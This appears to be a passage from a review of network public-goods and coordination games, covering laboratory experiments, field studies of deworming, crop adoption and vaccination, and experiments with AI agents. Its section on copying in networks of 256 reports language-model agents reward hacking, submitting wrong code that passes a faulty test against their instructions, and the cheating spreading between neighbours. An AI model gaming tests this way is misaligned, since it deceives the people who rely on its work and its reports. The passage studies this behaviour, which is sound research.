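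In the densest network, B, C and D can sustain cooperation among themselves, and each then earns 66.67 points instead of 50. They cooperated 74 per cent of the time, while A and E almost never did. People mostly reached the efficient equilibrium with complements, but not with substitutes. Charness and colleagues attribute the difference to the players' interests, since nobody in the coordination game loses when B, C and D cooperate, whereas the efficient equilibrium in the best-shot game requires particular players to pay so that others can free-ride. Cooperation among B, C and D can still break down. In one of the four pools of ten people, they cooperated only 11 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds.

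Players who knew only their degree did much worse. At p = 0.2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to cooperate. At p = 0.8, there is a second equilibrium in which players with 2 or 3 links cooperate.

| Links | Cooperated, p = 0.2 | Cooperated, p = 0.8 | Last ten rounds, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | almost never |
| 2 | 18% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 44% | 51% | 15% |

Players with more links cooperated more, as the theory predicts for complements, but players tried cooperating and then gave it up. Players with 3 links tried it almost half the time even at p = 0.2, where no equilibrium includes cooperation.

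To test whether near-certainty was enough for cooperation, Charness and colleagues recruited another 40 people and set p to 0.95. Over the whole session, 68 per cent of players with 2 links and 76 per cent of players with 3 cooperated, about the same as when B, C and D knew their positions. But cooperation declined over time, to estimated rates of 42 and 39 per cent in the last round, compared with 75 and 69 per cent with full information.

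With full information, a player in the triangle gains by cooperating if each of the other two is at least 75 per cent likely to cooperate. At p = 0.95, a player with 2 links needs neighbours with 2 or more links to be 78 per cent likely to cooperate, and at p = 0.8 the figure is 86 per cent. The rise to 86 per cent helps to explain the collapse at p = 0.8, but the rise from 75 to 78 per cent is very small. Charness and colleagues suggest that players stay out because people overestimate small risks and because a cooperator whose partners both stay out loses 50 points, three times the possible gain of 16.67. Players who see others staying out may then stay out too.

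This evidence is weaker than the estimates suggest, because cooperation collapsed in two of the four pools at p = 0.95 and in one of the four with full information. With full information, the densest network also came up in only about a third of rounds, so B, C and D had fewer occasions to be disappointed than at p = 0.95.

### Denser and more clustered networks

The next sessions show that uncertainty about the network doesn't always destroy cooperation. Charness and colleagues added one link to each of the three networks so that each contained a group able to sustain cooperation, and another 120 people played the coordination game on them. When the densest network had probability 0.2, 72 per cent of players with 2 links and 95 per cent of those with 3 cooperated, among those who knew only their degree. At 0.8, the figures were 79 and 96 per cent.

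In the 0.8 condition, a player with 2 links had a 7 per cent chance of having only one neighbour with a reason to cooperate, the same risk as at p = 0.95 in the earlier sessions, where cooperation faded. One difference is that players with 3 links now had three potential cooperators as neighbours in about two cases out of three, so one could drop out and still leave two. In the earlier networks, every player with 3 links had at least one neighbour who had a single link and never cooperated.

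Two of the new networks have five links each, but one contains a triangle and the other a ring of four. With full information, the players who should cooperate in the efficient equilibrium did so 71 per cent of the time in the network with the triangle and 64 per cent in the one with the ring. The rate was higher with the triangle in all four pools, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. Earlier experiments that Charness and colleagues review also suggest that clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other, helps people reach the better equilibrium. In one, groups of three quickly settled on the better equilibrium of a coordination game, while people on a ring of eight, who also had two neighbours each, eventually settled on the safer one.

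The last sessions put 180 participants in networks of 20. Participants saw the network but knew only their own degree. The first network had 20 links and the other two had 27. The second and third had the same degree distribution, but only the third had any clustering.

| Links | 20 links, no clustering | 27 links, no clustering | 27 links, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 88% | 93% |
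| 3 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks have the same two equilibria, one in which nobody cooperates and one in which everybody with at least 2 links does. Which one people reached depended on the number of links. On the sparse network, cooperation faded in two of the three sessions, until only some of the players with 4 links still cooperated. On the denser networks, which have seven more links, it lasted in every session.

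Proposition 7 does not determine which equilibrium players will reach, but the payoffs may explain why the denser networks sustained cooperation. If everybody with at least 2 links cooperates, a player with 2 links earns 55.6 points on average in the sparse network and 66.7 in the other two. The gain over the safe 50 points is three times as large in the denser networks, so a player can tolerate more mistakes by others. Clustering had no significant effect, but cooperation in the second network was already so high that clustering could have raised it only slightly.

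### When people can contribute any amount

Players reach equilibrium more easily when they choose between only two actions. By contrast, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, tested Bramoullé and Kranton's model of divisible contributions. In groups of four, 300 students played on the six possible connected networks, choosing a contribution between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The same four people kept the same positions for 20 rounds and saw everybody's contributions and earnings after each round.

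Only 2.4 per cent of decisions were part of an exact equilibrium, or 5.4 per cent if each contribution could differ from its equilibrium value by 0.1. Four players with 101 options each have about 104 million possible outcomes, so even these low rates are far above chance. But they are far below the rates in the two-action game, which suggests that the close fit Charness and colleagues reported is partly due to the simplicity of the choice.

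The differences between positions were clearer.

| Network | Position | Links | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | centre | 3 | 0.34 | 65.5 |
| Star | outer | 1 | 0.56 | 24.0 |
| Line | middle | 2 | 0.39 | 43.0 |
| Line | end | 1 | 0.51 | 25.3 |
| All linked except one pair | linked to all | 3 | 0.30 | 47.4 |
| All linked except one pair | the unlinked pair | 2 | 0.37 | 32.5 |

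Players with more links contributed less and earned more, as in the threshold equilibrium, although the players knew the whole network. Whenever a group on the star network reached an exact equilibrium, it was the one in which the outer players contribute, never the one in which only the centre does.

Groups rarely settled into an equilibrium. Rosenkranz and Weitzel counted a group as converged if it stayed in an exact equilibrium for three rounds in a row, and this happened only five times. All five cases were equilibria that are stable under Bramoullé and Kranton's condition. Overall, players earned about 12 per cent less than they would have in the best equilibrium of their network.

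People coordinate better when they can watch one another and adjust. In *Social preferences on networks* (Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024), 120 students could change their contributions continuously until the round ended at a random moment between 30 and 90 seconds, and only their final contributions counted. On the star, 16 per cent of rounds ended exactly in the equilibrium where the outer players contribute, about three times the rate that Rosenkranz and Weitzel found. Again, no round ended with the centre contributing for everyone.

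Rezaei and colleagues argue that concern for others helps to explain why. Suppose the centre of a star contributes the full amount and the outer players contribute nothing. Each outer player is then better off than the centre and, at the margin, loses nothing by contributing a little. Even a weak dislike of inequality is enough to make an outer player start contributing, and the centre then cuts back. If the outer players are the ones contributing, the centre already has more than enough and contributing would noticeably lower its payoff, so a weak dislike of inequality does not change its choice. A dislike of inequality therefore favours the equilibrium in which the best-connected player earns most.

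They tested this by estimating from each student's choices how much that student cared about others' earnings. About 29 per cent disliked earning either more or less than others, and only 4 per cent cared only about their own payoff. Yet contributions were no more equal than they would have been among selfish players. Groups whose preferences suited their positions coordinated better. Among students with moderate concern for others, pairs with suitable preferences split the cost equally at the exact equilibrium amount 40 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for other pairs. The estimates come from the same choices they are meant to explain, so the method itself may produce part of this link.

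Of the pairs, 32 per cent ended a round with an exact equal split, but groups of four people who were all linked to one another did so only once in 120 rounds. Another 25 of those rounds ended with unequal contributions that added up to the right amount. Rezaei and colleagues object that equal sharing is impossible when people can only contribute or not contribute, as in the Innsbruck experiment. This objection matters for goods that people can divide, such as time spent on a joint project, but much less for a vaccination.

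### Unequal networks and the prisoner's dilemma

Simulated players who copy better-earning neighbours cooperate far more in the prisoner's dilemma when the network has hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this with people in Zaragoza, in the largest experiment described here. They placed 625 participants on a grid where each had four neighbours, and 604 on an unequal network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Players repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once.

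*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) reanalyses the data and reports that cooperation started at about 60 per cent and settled at around 35 per cent on both networks. The hubs made no visible difference to the overall level.

People do not seem to imitate one another in the way the simulations had assumed. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews the four prisoner's dilemma experiments that had by then placed at least 100 people on a fixed network. Participants could see what their neighbours earned but did not copy the higher earners. Most alternated between two moods. In a cooperative mood, they were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. In a defecting mood, they mostly defected whatever their neighbours had done. Small minorities nearly always cooperated or nearly always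 defected.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modelled these types of player using behaviour measured in an earlier experiment on a grid. In the model, the network did not change the level of cooperation compared with a population in which anyone can meet anyone. A hub's high earnings influence its neighbours only if they compare earnings, but these players respond instead to how much cooperation they received.

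A smaller online study reached a similar conclusion for a public goods game. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, placed groups of 24 people on five networks, ranging from separate, tightly knit groups to a random network. Across 113 experiments, network structure had no significant effect on average contributions. Generous behaviour spread only to direct neighbours.

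These findings are consistent with the threshold theory, in which degree plays no role in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The network did change behaviour in Innsbruck and Utrecht, in games where degree should matter. The one-shot theory does not explain why a third of the players in Zaragoza kept cooperating, whatever the network.

### Limits of the laboratory

The threshold prediction for the best-shot game has been tested directly only on networks of five people with at most three links each. In such a small network, players can infer a good deal about who their neighbours are from their own degree, but most of the theory's sharpest results assume that they can infer nothing. The 20-person sessions used only the coordination game, and those participants saw a drawing of the network, which people outside a laboratory rarely have.

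The experimenters also decided who was linked to whom. Because the computer assigned positions at random, differences between players with 1 link and players with 3 cannot come from their personalities. Outside the laboratory, people with many contacts may be more sociable or richer than others, and people can drop a neighbour who never contributes. Charness and colleagues argue that fixed links fairly represent housing neighbourhoods and groups of co-workers, which change slowly compared with how often their members interact. *Endogenous network formation in local public goods* (Chen, Lane and McDonald, 2025) instead reports an experiment in which networks form during the game.

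Participants read the payoffs and the value of p, played practice rounds, and then made the same decision 40 times with feedback after each. Some of the agreement with theory came only with experience, such as the rise to 78 per cent among players with 2 links in the best-shot game. By contrast, people decide whether to have a flu vaccination once a year and may never learn whether a neighbour's vaccination protected them.

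The experimenter chose whether actions were substitutes or complements. The results show how people respond to each kind of incentive, but a health authority cannot use them to determine which kind its own citizens face.

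## Field studies of farming and health choices

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer from people's behaviour whether their choices are substitutes or complements. Galeotti and colleagues cite decades of field research on how contacts affect people's choices as a reason for their model, and they mention farming and vaccination among its uses. In the most informative field studies, chance decided whose contacts heard about a new drug or farming method first.

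### Deworming drugs in Kenya

A child who takes deworming drugs also protects other children, because worms spread through soil and water contaminated by infected people. In *The Illusion of Sustainability*, Kremer and Miguel (2007) estimate that protecting others accounts for three quarters of the social benefit of treatment. People should therefore be especially likely to free-ride on their neighbours' treatment.

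A Dutch charity and the Kenyan Ministry of Health offered deworming drugs at 75 primary schools in Busia, a poor farming district where over 90 per cent of pupils had worms. They could not start everywhere at once, so they went down alphabetical lists and put every third school in the same group. One group of 25 schools started in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001. In 2001 the researchers asked 1,678 parents from the second and third groups whom they talked to and which schools those people's children attended. The average parent named 10.2 contacts with children in primary school. Of these, 1.9 had children at a different school that had started in 1998 or 1999.

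About 61 per cent of the households had a child who took the drugs in 2001. Among parents with the same number of contacts overall, each extra contact at an early school lowered the likelihood that their child took the drugs by 3.1 percentage points. Contacts of contacts had a similar effect. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. When Kremer and Miguel also took account of how many early-school pupils lived nearby, the estimate for direct contacts shrank by more than a third and could have been due to chance.

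Kremer and Miguel consider four ways in which other people's treatment could affect a parent's decision. Parents might imitate others, or learn from them how to use the drugs, for instance with food to avoid side effects. Both would raise take-up. Parents might also face less infection because others had taken the drugs, which would lower take-up. Finally, they might learn how much good the drugs do, which could raise or lower it. Kremer and Miguel think infection explains little of the fall in take-up, because children catch worms from their surroundings and not directly from the families their parents talk to. That leaves disappointment with the drugs as the main explanation. Children soon became infected again, and among parents in the last group who had finished primary school, the share who called the drugs "very effective" fell from 59 to 45 per cent within months of the drugs arriving.

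Their model of learning shows why more information can lower take-up. Suppose a parent expects a benefit of 10 from the drugs, the true private benefit is 4, and the burden of effort and side effects is 6. Each contact reports the true benefit, and the parent gives each report the same weight as their own first guess. One report lowers the expected benefit to 7, and the parent still accepts the drugs. Three reports lower it to 5.5, and the parent refuses. More information can raise take-up if the parent starts out too pessimistic. With a first guess of 1 and a burden of 3, one report raises the expected benefit only to 2.5, but three raise it to 3.25, and the parent accepts.

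The Kenyan parents therefore behaved as if their actions were strategic substitutes, but their payoffs were unlike those of the best-shot game, in which a household can borrow a neighbour's ladder. Parents cannot borrow a friend's deworming tablet, but they can rely on a low level of infection in the whole area, whoever their friends are. Kremer and Miguel even assume in their model that the private benefit of treatment is the same however many others take it, which would make treatment decisions neither substitutes nor complements.

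### Why similar friends prove little

Without the staggered start, a researcher might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data, that parents copy one another. A child was about 8.5 percentage points more likely to take the drugs if the share of other children at the school who took them was 10 points higher. Each treated contact at the parent's own school was associated with a rise of 1.6 points in that likelihood, too small to distinguish from chance.

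But friends can behave alike without influencing each other. They may have similar incomes and beliefs, or share a headmaster who promotes the programme. Even if researchers could measure all such factors, they would still face what the economist Charles Manski, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), called the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour is made up of its members' choices, so a person who resembles the average may be following the group or may have helped produce that average.

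Two explanations could account for who plants a new crop in villages that differ only in how many farmers finished school. Under the first, a farmer's chance of planting is 10 per cent, plus half the village's planting rate, plus 20 percentage points if the farmer finished school. Under the second, neighbours' planting has no effect, but villages with more schooling get better advice. The chance is then 20 per cent, plus 20 points times the share of the village's farmers who finished school, plus 20 points if the farmer did. Both explanations predict the same planting rates in every village. Where half the farmers finished school, for example, 50 per cent of those farmers plant and 30 per cent of the others do. More data of this kind therefore could not show which explanation is right, but paying a few farmers to plant would lead others to follow only under the first.

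In Kenya, random assignment avoids this problem. A parent's choice could not have caused a contact's school to start early, and among parents with equally many contacts at project schools, only chance determined how many of those schools started early. Without random assignment, researchers have to model how links form, and their conclusions depend on how accurate that model is. *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026) models both which residents of 16 villages become linked, allowing for unmeasured traits, and who adopts a programme called U-Bridge.

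### A new crop in Mozambique

*Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (Bandiera and Rasul, 2006) compares farmers' decisions to adopt a new crop with those of their families and friends. Farmers were more likely to adopt as the number of adopters they knew rose from a low level, but less likely once they knew many. Farmers who already had better information about the crop responded less to others' adoption, which suggests that the influence worked at least partly through learning.

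This is an observational comparison, so the rise could partly reflect friends' similar land or attitudes. The fall is harder to explain this way, because similarity usually makes friends' choices more alike than influence alone would.

If knowledge is scarce at first, people's actions can be complements early on and substitutes later. A farmer who knows nobody growing a crop cannot judge whether it is worth the trouble, and a first few adopters provide that knowledge. A farmer with many friends who grow it can wait a season, watch their harvests and avoid the risk of failure. Neither half of the 2010 theory covers the whole range.

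Farmers with an intermediate number of friends can then cooperate while the least and best connected do not, which happens in neither the best-shot game nor the coordination game. Suppose, as an invented example, that planting gains a farmer 1 if one or two friends plant and loses 1 otherwise. Let 40 per cent of farmers have one friend, 40 per cent have three and 20 per cent have eight. In one equilibrium, only the farmers with three friends plant. A friend then plants with probability 0.375, and the expected gain from planting is −0.25 with one friend, 0.41 with three and −0.31 with eight.

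### Choosing the first adopters in Malawi

If farmers need to hear from several people before they try something new, it matters who hears first. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues tested this in 200 Malawian villages in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021). They studied pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used it the year before. It raised yields by 44 per cent for the farmers the project trained.

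Government advisers trained two farmers in every village. The researchers varied only how these farmers were chosen, using each of four approaches in 50 villages. They first asked villagers whom they consulted about farming, and two of the approaches used these links to simulate which pair would spread the farming method furthest. One assumed that most farmers need two informed contacts, and it usually selected two well-connected people. The other assumed that one contact is enough, and it selected one well-connected person and one on the edge of the village. The third approach also assumed two contacts but guessed the links from where people lived. In the remaining villages, the advisers chose as they normally would.

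| Basis for choosing the two farmers | Their average number of contacts | Villages where anyone else adopted by year 3 | Adoption rate in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, assuming two informed contacts are needed | 17.5 and 13.4 | 85% | 11.1% |
| Links, assuming one is enough | 16.6 and 6.7 | 73% | 8.1% |
| Distance between homes | 9.5 and 6.3 | 73% | 8.8% |
| Advisers' own choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | 54% | 7.5% |

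The starkest difference is in the third column. In nearly half the villages where the advisers chose the pair to be trained, nobody else had taken up pit planting after three years. That is hard to explain if one informed contact is enough. In the researchers' simulations under that assumption, 85 per cent of those villages had an adopter by the second year, but only 42 per cent actually did.

Beaman and colleagues illustrate the reason with a network of eight farmers. If a farmer needs only one informed contact to become informed, 70 per cent of the possible starting pairs inform everybody within two rounds. If a farmer needs two, 40 per cent of the pairs inform nobody else, and even the best pair reaches only three of the other six.

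The researchers also compared individual farmers. Some had links to two likely trainees, and chance decided whether their village was one where those two were trained. After a year, 22 per cent of farmers with no trained contacts had heard of pit planting, and farmers with two were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of it. One trained contact made almost no difference. In the second year, two trained contacts raised adoption by 3.9 percentage points and one by 1.2.

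The evidence is stronger for knowledge than for action. The gap between 3.9 and 1.2 points could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between 85 and 73 per cent of villages. The evidence that people need two contacts is stronger where the method was least familiar. By the third year there, training two well-connected people had raised adoption by 8.3 points more than training the people the advisers chose, compared with 2.1 points more for training the pair that would be best if one contact were enough.

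These farmers' choices look like complements, much as in the coordination game, where one cooperating neighbour is not enough. But the contacts mattered because they had been trained, whether or not they dug pits themselves. Adoption was 11 per cent or less, so few farmers could have known many adopters, and the experiment could not have revealed a later downturn like the one in Mozambique.

### Health advice in Honduras and vaccination in Hungary

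One cheap way to find well-connected people is to use the friendship paradox and ask villagers to name a friend. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, used this method in isolated Honduran villages and tracked 117 outcomes covering knowledge, attitudes and practices. Starting with nominated friends reduced the number of households a programme had to treat to reach a given level of uptake in the village. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, as in Malawi, and outcomes that were easier to adopt spread further. These results favour complements, but they concern how far well-connected people's influence spreads and do not show whether those people are quicker to act themselves.

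Evidence conflicts on vaccination, which Galeotti and colleagues use as their example of substitutes. *Vaccination homophily in ego contact networks during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports two Hungarian surveys in which the best predictor of whether people had a COVID-19 vaccine was the share of their contacts they believed to be vaccinated. The association was strongest among family and close friends. This looks like complements, but relatives also share doctors and opinions, and people may guess wrongly about their contacts. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had people play a computer game about an imaginary influenza, and players were less likely to vaccinate after seeing more of their group do so. The game isolates the incentive to free-ride, which the surveys cannot separate from everything else that friends have in common.

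### Does the number of contacts predict action?

In Kenya, parents who named more contacts were more likely to have their children treated, by 1.9 percentage points per contact. Kremer and Miguel do not interpret this as an effect of having contacts, because the programme randomised which schools started early but not how sociable parents were. Sociable parents may already have had a more favourable view of the drugs. When the estimates are added up, a parent with one additional contact whose children attended an early school was about as likely to accept the drugs as a parent without that contact. The negative effect appears only in the comparison between contacts at early schools and contacts at late schools.

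The comparison in Malawi is rougher. The pairs of farmers that researchers chose by village links had far more contacts than those they chose by distance, but about 30 per cent of trained farmers adopted pit planting in the first year under both methods. All had received training and the promise of a small gift, and with about 100 trained farmers per method, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

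Degree may also change in response to the programme under study. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) describes 22 months of health education in 110 Honduran villages, where researchers varied the share of participating households from none to all. The programme altered the villagers' ties, so a researcher who counts links afterwards may mistake a result of people's choices for a cause.

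These studies mainly test the 2010 model's starting point, that what a person's contacts do or know changes what that person does. In Kenya, a randomly assigned fee of about 30 US cents per child, which raised the cost of cooperating (c), also cut take-up from 75 to 18 per cent. The best-shot game implies such a fall, but so does almost any theory of demand.

None of the studies tests whether behaviour switches at a particular degree, whether better-connected neighbours make a person of given degree cooperate more in a game of substitutes, or whether well-connected people end up better off. Unlike the players in the model, the villagers already knew their contacts and could watch them for years. A direct test would have to randomly assign people different numbers of future contacts, for example by placing new trainees in work groups of different sizes, and tell them the size of their group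 but not who is in it before they decide whether to get vaccinated.

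## Experiments with artificial agents on networks

Experimenters can choose how many contacts an artificial agent has and control what it knows about them, which is rarely possible in field studies of people. They can also repeat the same game thousands of times. Most experiments so far have used games other than the two that Galeotti and colleagues analyse. These experiments show how programs respond to their neighbours, but not whether behaviour switches at a threshold degree.

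### Learning to repair in a supply chain

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually repeats the ones that earn it a reward. Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind used this method to train agents in a small simulated world, described in *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*. Four agents each own one station in a supply chain. An agent earns 1 point for every item it processes, which then moves to the next station. After each item, the station has a one in four chance of breaking down, and repairing it takes two agents. The agent that comes to help earns nothing for the repair and loses time at its own station.

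Eight agents trained in changing groups of four, at randomly drawn stations. When the stations formed a single line, a typical run went through four phases.

| Training steps | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 million | Agents process items but do not yet know when repairing pays |
| 20 to 40 million | The agent at station 2 repairs station 1 |
| 40 to 120 million | The agent at station 1 repairs station 2 in return, and the agent at station 4 repairs station 3 |
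| After 120 million | The agent at station 3 repairs station 4 in return |

An agent benefits directly from repairing the station before its own, because no items arrive while that station is broken. It benefits from repairing the station after its own only because that station's owner would otherwise stop helping. Bakker and colleagues checked this by placing an agent at station 3 that had never learned to help. The agent at station 4 then stopped repairing station 3. This resembles the repeated games of Dall'Asta and colleagues, in which each contributor in a pair stops if the other does. The amount of mutual repair still varied a good deal between the eight runs.

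Cooperation weakened when stations could also repair themselves. Agents helped each other less evenly, and the group did not earn a significantly higher reward. When each agent always had the same station, the agents did not learn to help at all.

The layout of links determined who helped whom. The table gives the average reward at each station in three branching layouts.

| Layout | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Station 4 |
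|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 supplies 2 and 3; 3 supplies 4 | 126 | 4 | 56 | 49 |
| 1 supplies 2; 2 supplies 3 and 4 | 136 | 117 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 supplies 2 and 3; both supply 4 | 119 | 31 | 31 | 17 |

In the first layout, the agents at stations 3 and 4 repaired each other's stations, but no agent had much reason to repair station 2, which supplies no other station. In the second, the agents at stations 1 and 2 repaired each other's stations. In the third, training could end in several patterns of help, so rewards varied widely between runs.

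Degree predicts these rewards poorly. In the first layout, stations 2 and 4 have one link each, yet station 4 earned twelve times as much as station 2. Links in the chain run one way, and an agent's reward depends on its position, whereas a player in the best-shot or coordination game needs to know only how many neighbours cooperate.

### Language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, placed 50 agents on networks with about four links per agent and had them play the prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds or more. Llama 3.2, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, chose every agent's actions. The instructions gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and described its history with the neighbour it was playing, that neighbour's type, and the share of the agent's neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

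In the regular network, every agent had four links. A small-world network starts as a ring in which agents are linked to those nearby, and some links then move to random places. The scale-free network had a few hubs. The table gives the percentage of links on which both agents cooperated, in three runs with different random draws.

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 48 | 65 | 52 |
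| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 46 | 63 | 51 |
| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 37 | 58 | 48 |
| Scale-free | 42 | 55 | 46 |

The regular network had the most cooperation in every run, but cooperation in the same network varied by up to 21 percentage points between runs, more than it differed between networks within any run. With Google's Gemma 3, the order was different, and agents cooperated on 18 per cent of links in the scale-free network and 14 per cent in the regular one.

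Qiu attributes the regular network's lead to clustering, which lets groups of cooperators support each other, but the regular network was the least clustered of the four, with a coefficient of 0.09 against 0.34 for the first small-world network. Equal degrees may be a better explanation, since moving more links makes degrees more unequal and the scale-free network is the most unequal. If so, hubs did not help these agents the way they help simulated players who copy high earners.

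Changing the hubs' personalities did affect cooperation in Qiu's experiments. When the five best-connected agents were "Consuls", a type that values harmony and cooperation, both agents cooperated on 67 per cent of links. The figure was 28 per cent when the hubs were "Commanders", who pursue success and efficiency, and 44 per cent when they had random types. In another run, the gap between Consuls and Commanders was smaller, at 55 against 28 per cent.

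Part of this effect is arithmetic. If the five hubs had 10 links each and none to one another, 50 of the network's 96 links would include a hub. If the hubs never cooperated, the rate could not exceed 48 per cent, even if everybody else always did. Measuring how far hubs influence others would require looking only at links between agents who are not hubs.

The results also depend heavily on the instructions. When pairs of agents played without personality descriptions, they cooperated only 7 per cent of the time. On the networks, removing the sentence about neighbours' behaviour from the instructions cut mutual cooperation to 23–25 per cent, and the differences between networks disappeared. The agents were therefore responding to what their neighbours did.

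None of this tests the threshold theory, in which degree plays no role in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Qiu also ran a stag hunt and a snowdrift game, and cooperation was again highest on the regular network, at 59 and 57 per cent. Those games are closer to the coordination and best-shot games, but the agents chose separately for each neighbour, so an agent with ten neighbours was playing ten two-player games. In the 2010 model a player makes one choice that applies to all neighbours, which is why the number of neighbours matters.

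*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks previously used with people. The people had cooperated at similar levels on all the networks. As the title suggests, the agents resembled people in their overall level of cooperation but not in their individual behaviour.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

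A model's training may matter as much as the network it plays on. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game without a network for 15 rounds. Each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the group's members shared it equally. If all seven were in the same group, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent who gave it.

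Average contributions from four ordinary language models ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the range was 5.4 to 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, and its written explanations included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Another reasoning model, o3-mini, did not follow this pattern and kept giving about 11 tokens at its medium setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for two of the reasoning models, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, also found that language models' cooperation varied with the incentives and moved towards defection in the last rounds.

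Contributing nothing is the equilibrium of a one-shot public goods game, so these reasoning models came closer to the theory than the ordinary ones. In a best-shot game, however, a household that refuses to buy a ladder gets nothing if its neighbours refuse too, so an agent that calculates its own payoff should cooperate when it has few neighbours. The same calculation that lowers contributions in a public goods game could bring agents closer to the threshold equilibrium in a best-shot game.

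### Copying neighbours in networks of 256

The largest of these experiments concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents could pass that test only by producing the wrong answer it required, which their instructions forbade. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round.

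The share of agents cheating rose to 30 per cent within a few rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random (34 per cent) than when neighbours were linked to each other (26 per cent), but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

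The agents copied their neighbours' cheating as if their actions were complements, although a neighbour's cheating did not change what an agent gained by cheating. Seeing it did show the agent code that passed, which Vaid considers a possible reason for the copying, along with the signal that others tolerate cheating. The farmers in Malawi also gained knowledge from their trained contacts, whether or not those contacts dug pits.

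One example was nearly enough. In a separate experiment with small teams, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats an agent could see.

| Model | No cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If seeing one neighbour cheat is enough to make an agent cheat, better-connected agents should cheat more, because they are more likely to see it happen. When each neighbour cheats with probability 0.1, an agent with 2 neighbours has a 19 per cent chance of seeing a cheat, and an agent with 10 has a 65 per cent chance. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every agent had six neighbours. Models also differ greatly. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

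### Machine learning as a planner's tool

Researchers have also used machine learning to find good equilibria of the best-shot game itself. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), in *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, take the position of a planner who knows the whole network. Their program builds a maximal independent set one cooperator at a time, as Goyal's procedure does, so it always ends at an equilibrium. It chooses each addition by Monte Carlo tree search, which completes the set at random many times and favours the additions that led to the best results.

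The table gives average payoffs on networks of 15 to 100 players with c = 1/2.

| Method | Network with hubs | Random network | Small-world network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players best-reply from a random start | 0.691 | 0.866 | 0.779 |
| Add the best-connected player first | 0.779 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Dall'Asta and colleagues' payments | 0.794 | 0.903 | 0.813 |
| Tree search | 0.795 | 0.910 | 0.824 |

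Everybody has access to the good in equilibrium, so the average payoff is 1 minus half the share of cooperators. This means that on the networks with hubs, 41 per cent of players cooperated under tree search, compared with 62 per cent when players best-replied. Tree search barely improved on the method of Dall'Asta and colleagues on these networks, but its lead was larger when players had different costs. For example, its average payoff on small-world networks was then 0.876, against 0.817 for their method.

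Darvariu and colleagues also trained a graph neural network, a program that combines information about each player with information about their neighbours, to imitate the search. It achieved about 99.5 per cent or more of the search's score and was roughly a thousand times faster on the largest networks. However, a later survey by the same three researchers, *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), reports that learning methods still do worse than specialised solvers on intensively studied problems, such as finding the largest independent set. The 2021 comparison included no such solver, only an exhaustive search on the smallest networks.

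The method requires a map of all the links, which players in the 2010 model do not have. It also leaves open how a planner would get people to move to the equilibrium it finds.

### How to test the threshold on language models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to put language-model agents in a best-shot or coordination game and tell them only their own degree, so the threshold prediction is untested on such agents. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents play a public goods game in which the whole group shares the pool, so the network does not determine who benefits from a contribution. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a platform for studying language models in networks that change over time.

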